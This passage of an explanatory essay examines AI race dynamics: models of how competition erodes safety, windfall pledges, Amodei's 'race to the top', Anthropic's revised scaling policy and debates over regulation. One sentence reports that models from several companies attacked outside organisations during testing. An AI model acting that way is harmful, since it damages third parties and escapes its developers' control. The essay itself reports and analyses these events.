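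The model also includes "enmity," which measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. The second-placed team can win only by cutting its safety below the leader's by more than the leader's advantage in capability. It will not bother if the extra risk outweighs the gain from winning, which gives a simple rule:

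leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

In this model, a developer with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4. A larger lead allows more safety, so a developer only slightly ahead has little room for caution.

The table uses the paper's formulas with the highest possible capability set to 1, so the most capable team would have just enough capability to offset the full disadvantage of complete safety.

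| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In the model, danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising, and they acknowledged that secrecy can still make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model describes a single race with one prize, whereas real developers sell a series of AI models and can recover from coming second.

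Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to test a remedy in which every developer promises to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing matter less. If developers pledge half the prize and value the donations at 60% of winning, enmity of 1 falls to about 0.63, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can maintain a safety level of 0.32. They suggest making the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that nobody has to give up an advantage alone.

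In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M economist Gan (2026) compares one developer's restraint with a rule for all developers. The paper models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. With three developers racing, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes the developers' joint interests, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an existing scenario, so the comparison illustrates incentives and does not predict outcomes.

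In Gan's model, a racing developer bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and going faster improves its odds of winning. It will accept another month's delay only if the month reduces Gan's measure of accumulated danger by 0.083, whereas a reduction of 0.0025 is enough under the common rule. A voluntary promise to go at the common pace would collapse, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. A developer that slows down alone achieves only part of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. Gan leaves out the money developers earn from customers during the race, so his model is of little use for estimating the cost of delaying a product.

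### Whether good practice spread

Amodei believes competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "race to the top." In his account, Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals adopt it because they want the same recruits, customers and press coverage. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

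Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters. He also argues that Anthropic encourages others both to be safer and to race towards more powerful AI. Amodei concedes that being ahead gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field.

Rivals plausibly copied restraint in some cases. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, which tied safety measures to a model's abilities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable policies. In the clearest example from 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic on 12 September to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would match it. The Accord followed on 29 September. But evaluators cost a developer far less than months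 of lost sales, and the Accord has no penalties.

Limited releases are harder to attribute to Anthropic's example. OpenAI and Google both restricted access to new flagship models in September, five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. But OpenAI had used staged release for GPT-2 in 2019, and Astra had reached the Critical level in OpenAI's framework, which would have given any developer reason to restrict it.

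Accidents may have spread caution more effectively than good examples. Amodei gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the same thing had happened to them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists attacks on outside organizations by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models during testing, which the companies disclosed between July and September. OpenAI paused its training before Anthropic delayed its pretraining run, so if either company copied the other, it was Anthropic.

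Concern also spread among employees. By late July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier," a petition urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reported that they worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The petition is evidence of agreement across companies, but its signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any single company from slowing down, which contradicts the idea that one company's good example is enough to make rivals slow down.

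Competition has also lowered standards. Google hurried its reviews after ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI shortened its testing in 2025 although it had a safety framework by then. Meta and xAI launched new models in August 2026, and Chinese developers kept releasing theirs. The practices that spread fastest, such as written policies and access for evaluators, did not require companies to give up sales.

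### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing training or delaying deployment if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The next day, Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported Amodei's remarks on what Anthropic lost by holding Claude back in 2022.

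The new policy is consistent with the result from Armstrong and colleagues that a developer can be cautious only when it has a lead. Making caution depend on a lead also weakens the commitment, because the company judges for itself whether its lead is large enough and rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. Competitors had little reason to make an unconditional promise if even the developer most associated with restraint would not keep one.

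Anthropic's later behavior complicates this. It held Mythos back that spring even though its pledge was no longer in force. In June it called for a coordinated international pause but would join only if the others did. Good Morning America quoted Amodei as saying that all the relevant players, including geopolitical adversaries, would have to join a verifiable agreement. He added that he did not trust China at all. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep. The November delay did not depend on what rivals did, but Anthropic decides when the delay ends.

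### Whether restraint can last without a law

Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough. In June he proposed letting the government block dangerous models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. He wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution." Under his proposal, companies would take the first steps themselves and legislation would then bind everyone.

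Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the companies should not be shaping the rules at all. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He argues that evaluators embedded in banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators at an AI company either to be paid by the company's own backers or to earn far less than the engineers beside them and eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop. His objection to voluntary evaluators still stands, but he goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's September essay had already called on governments to require evaluators.

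Opponents of regulation also distrust Amodei. Reason (2025) argued that the rules he wants would benefit rich companies that can afford to comply and shut out smaller ones. Sacks called the regulator Amodei proposed "a DMV for AI," after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Amodei's proposal would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most start-ups but not one trying to catch up with the leaders.

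A draft bill that leaked in October would usually have let a developer with a model like Mythos decide for itself whether to delay release. Anthropic had been promoting the bill in Congress, according to Tech Trenches. Only the Commerce Department could have asked for a model to be stopped, and it would have had to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules, though an Anthropic official said two days later that the company would change that part. Amodei's November proposals went much further, but he named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.
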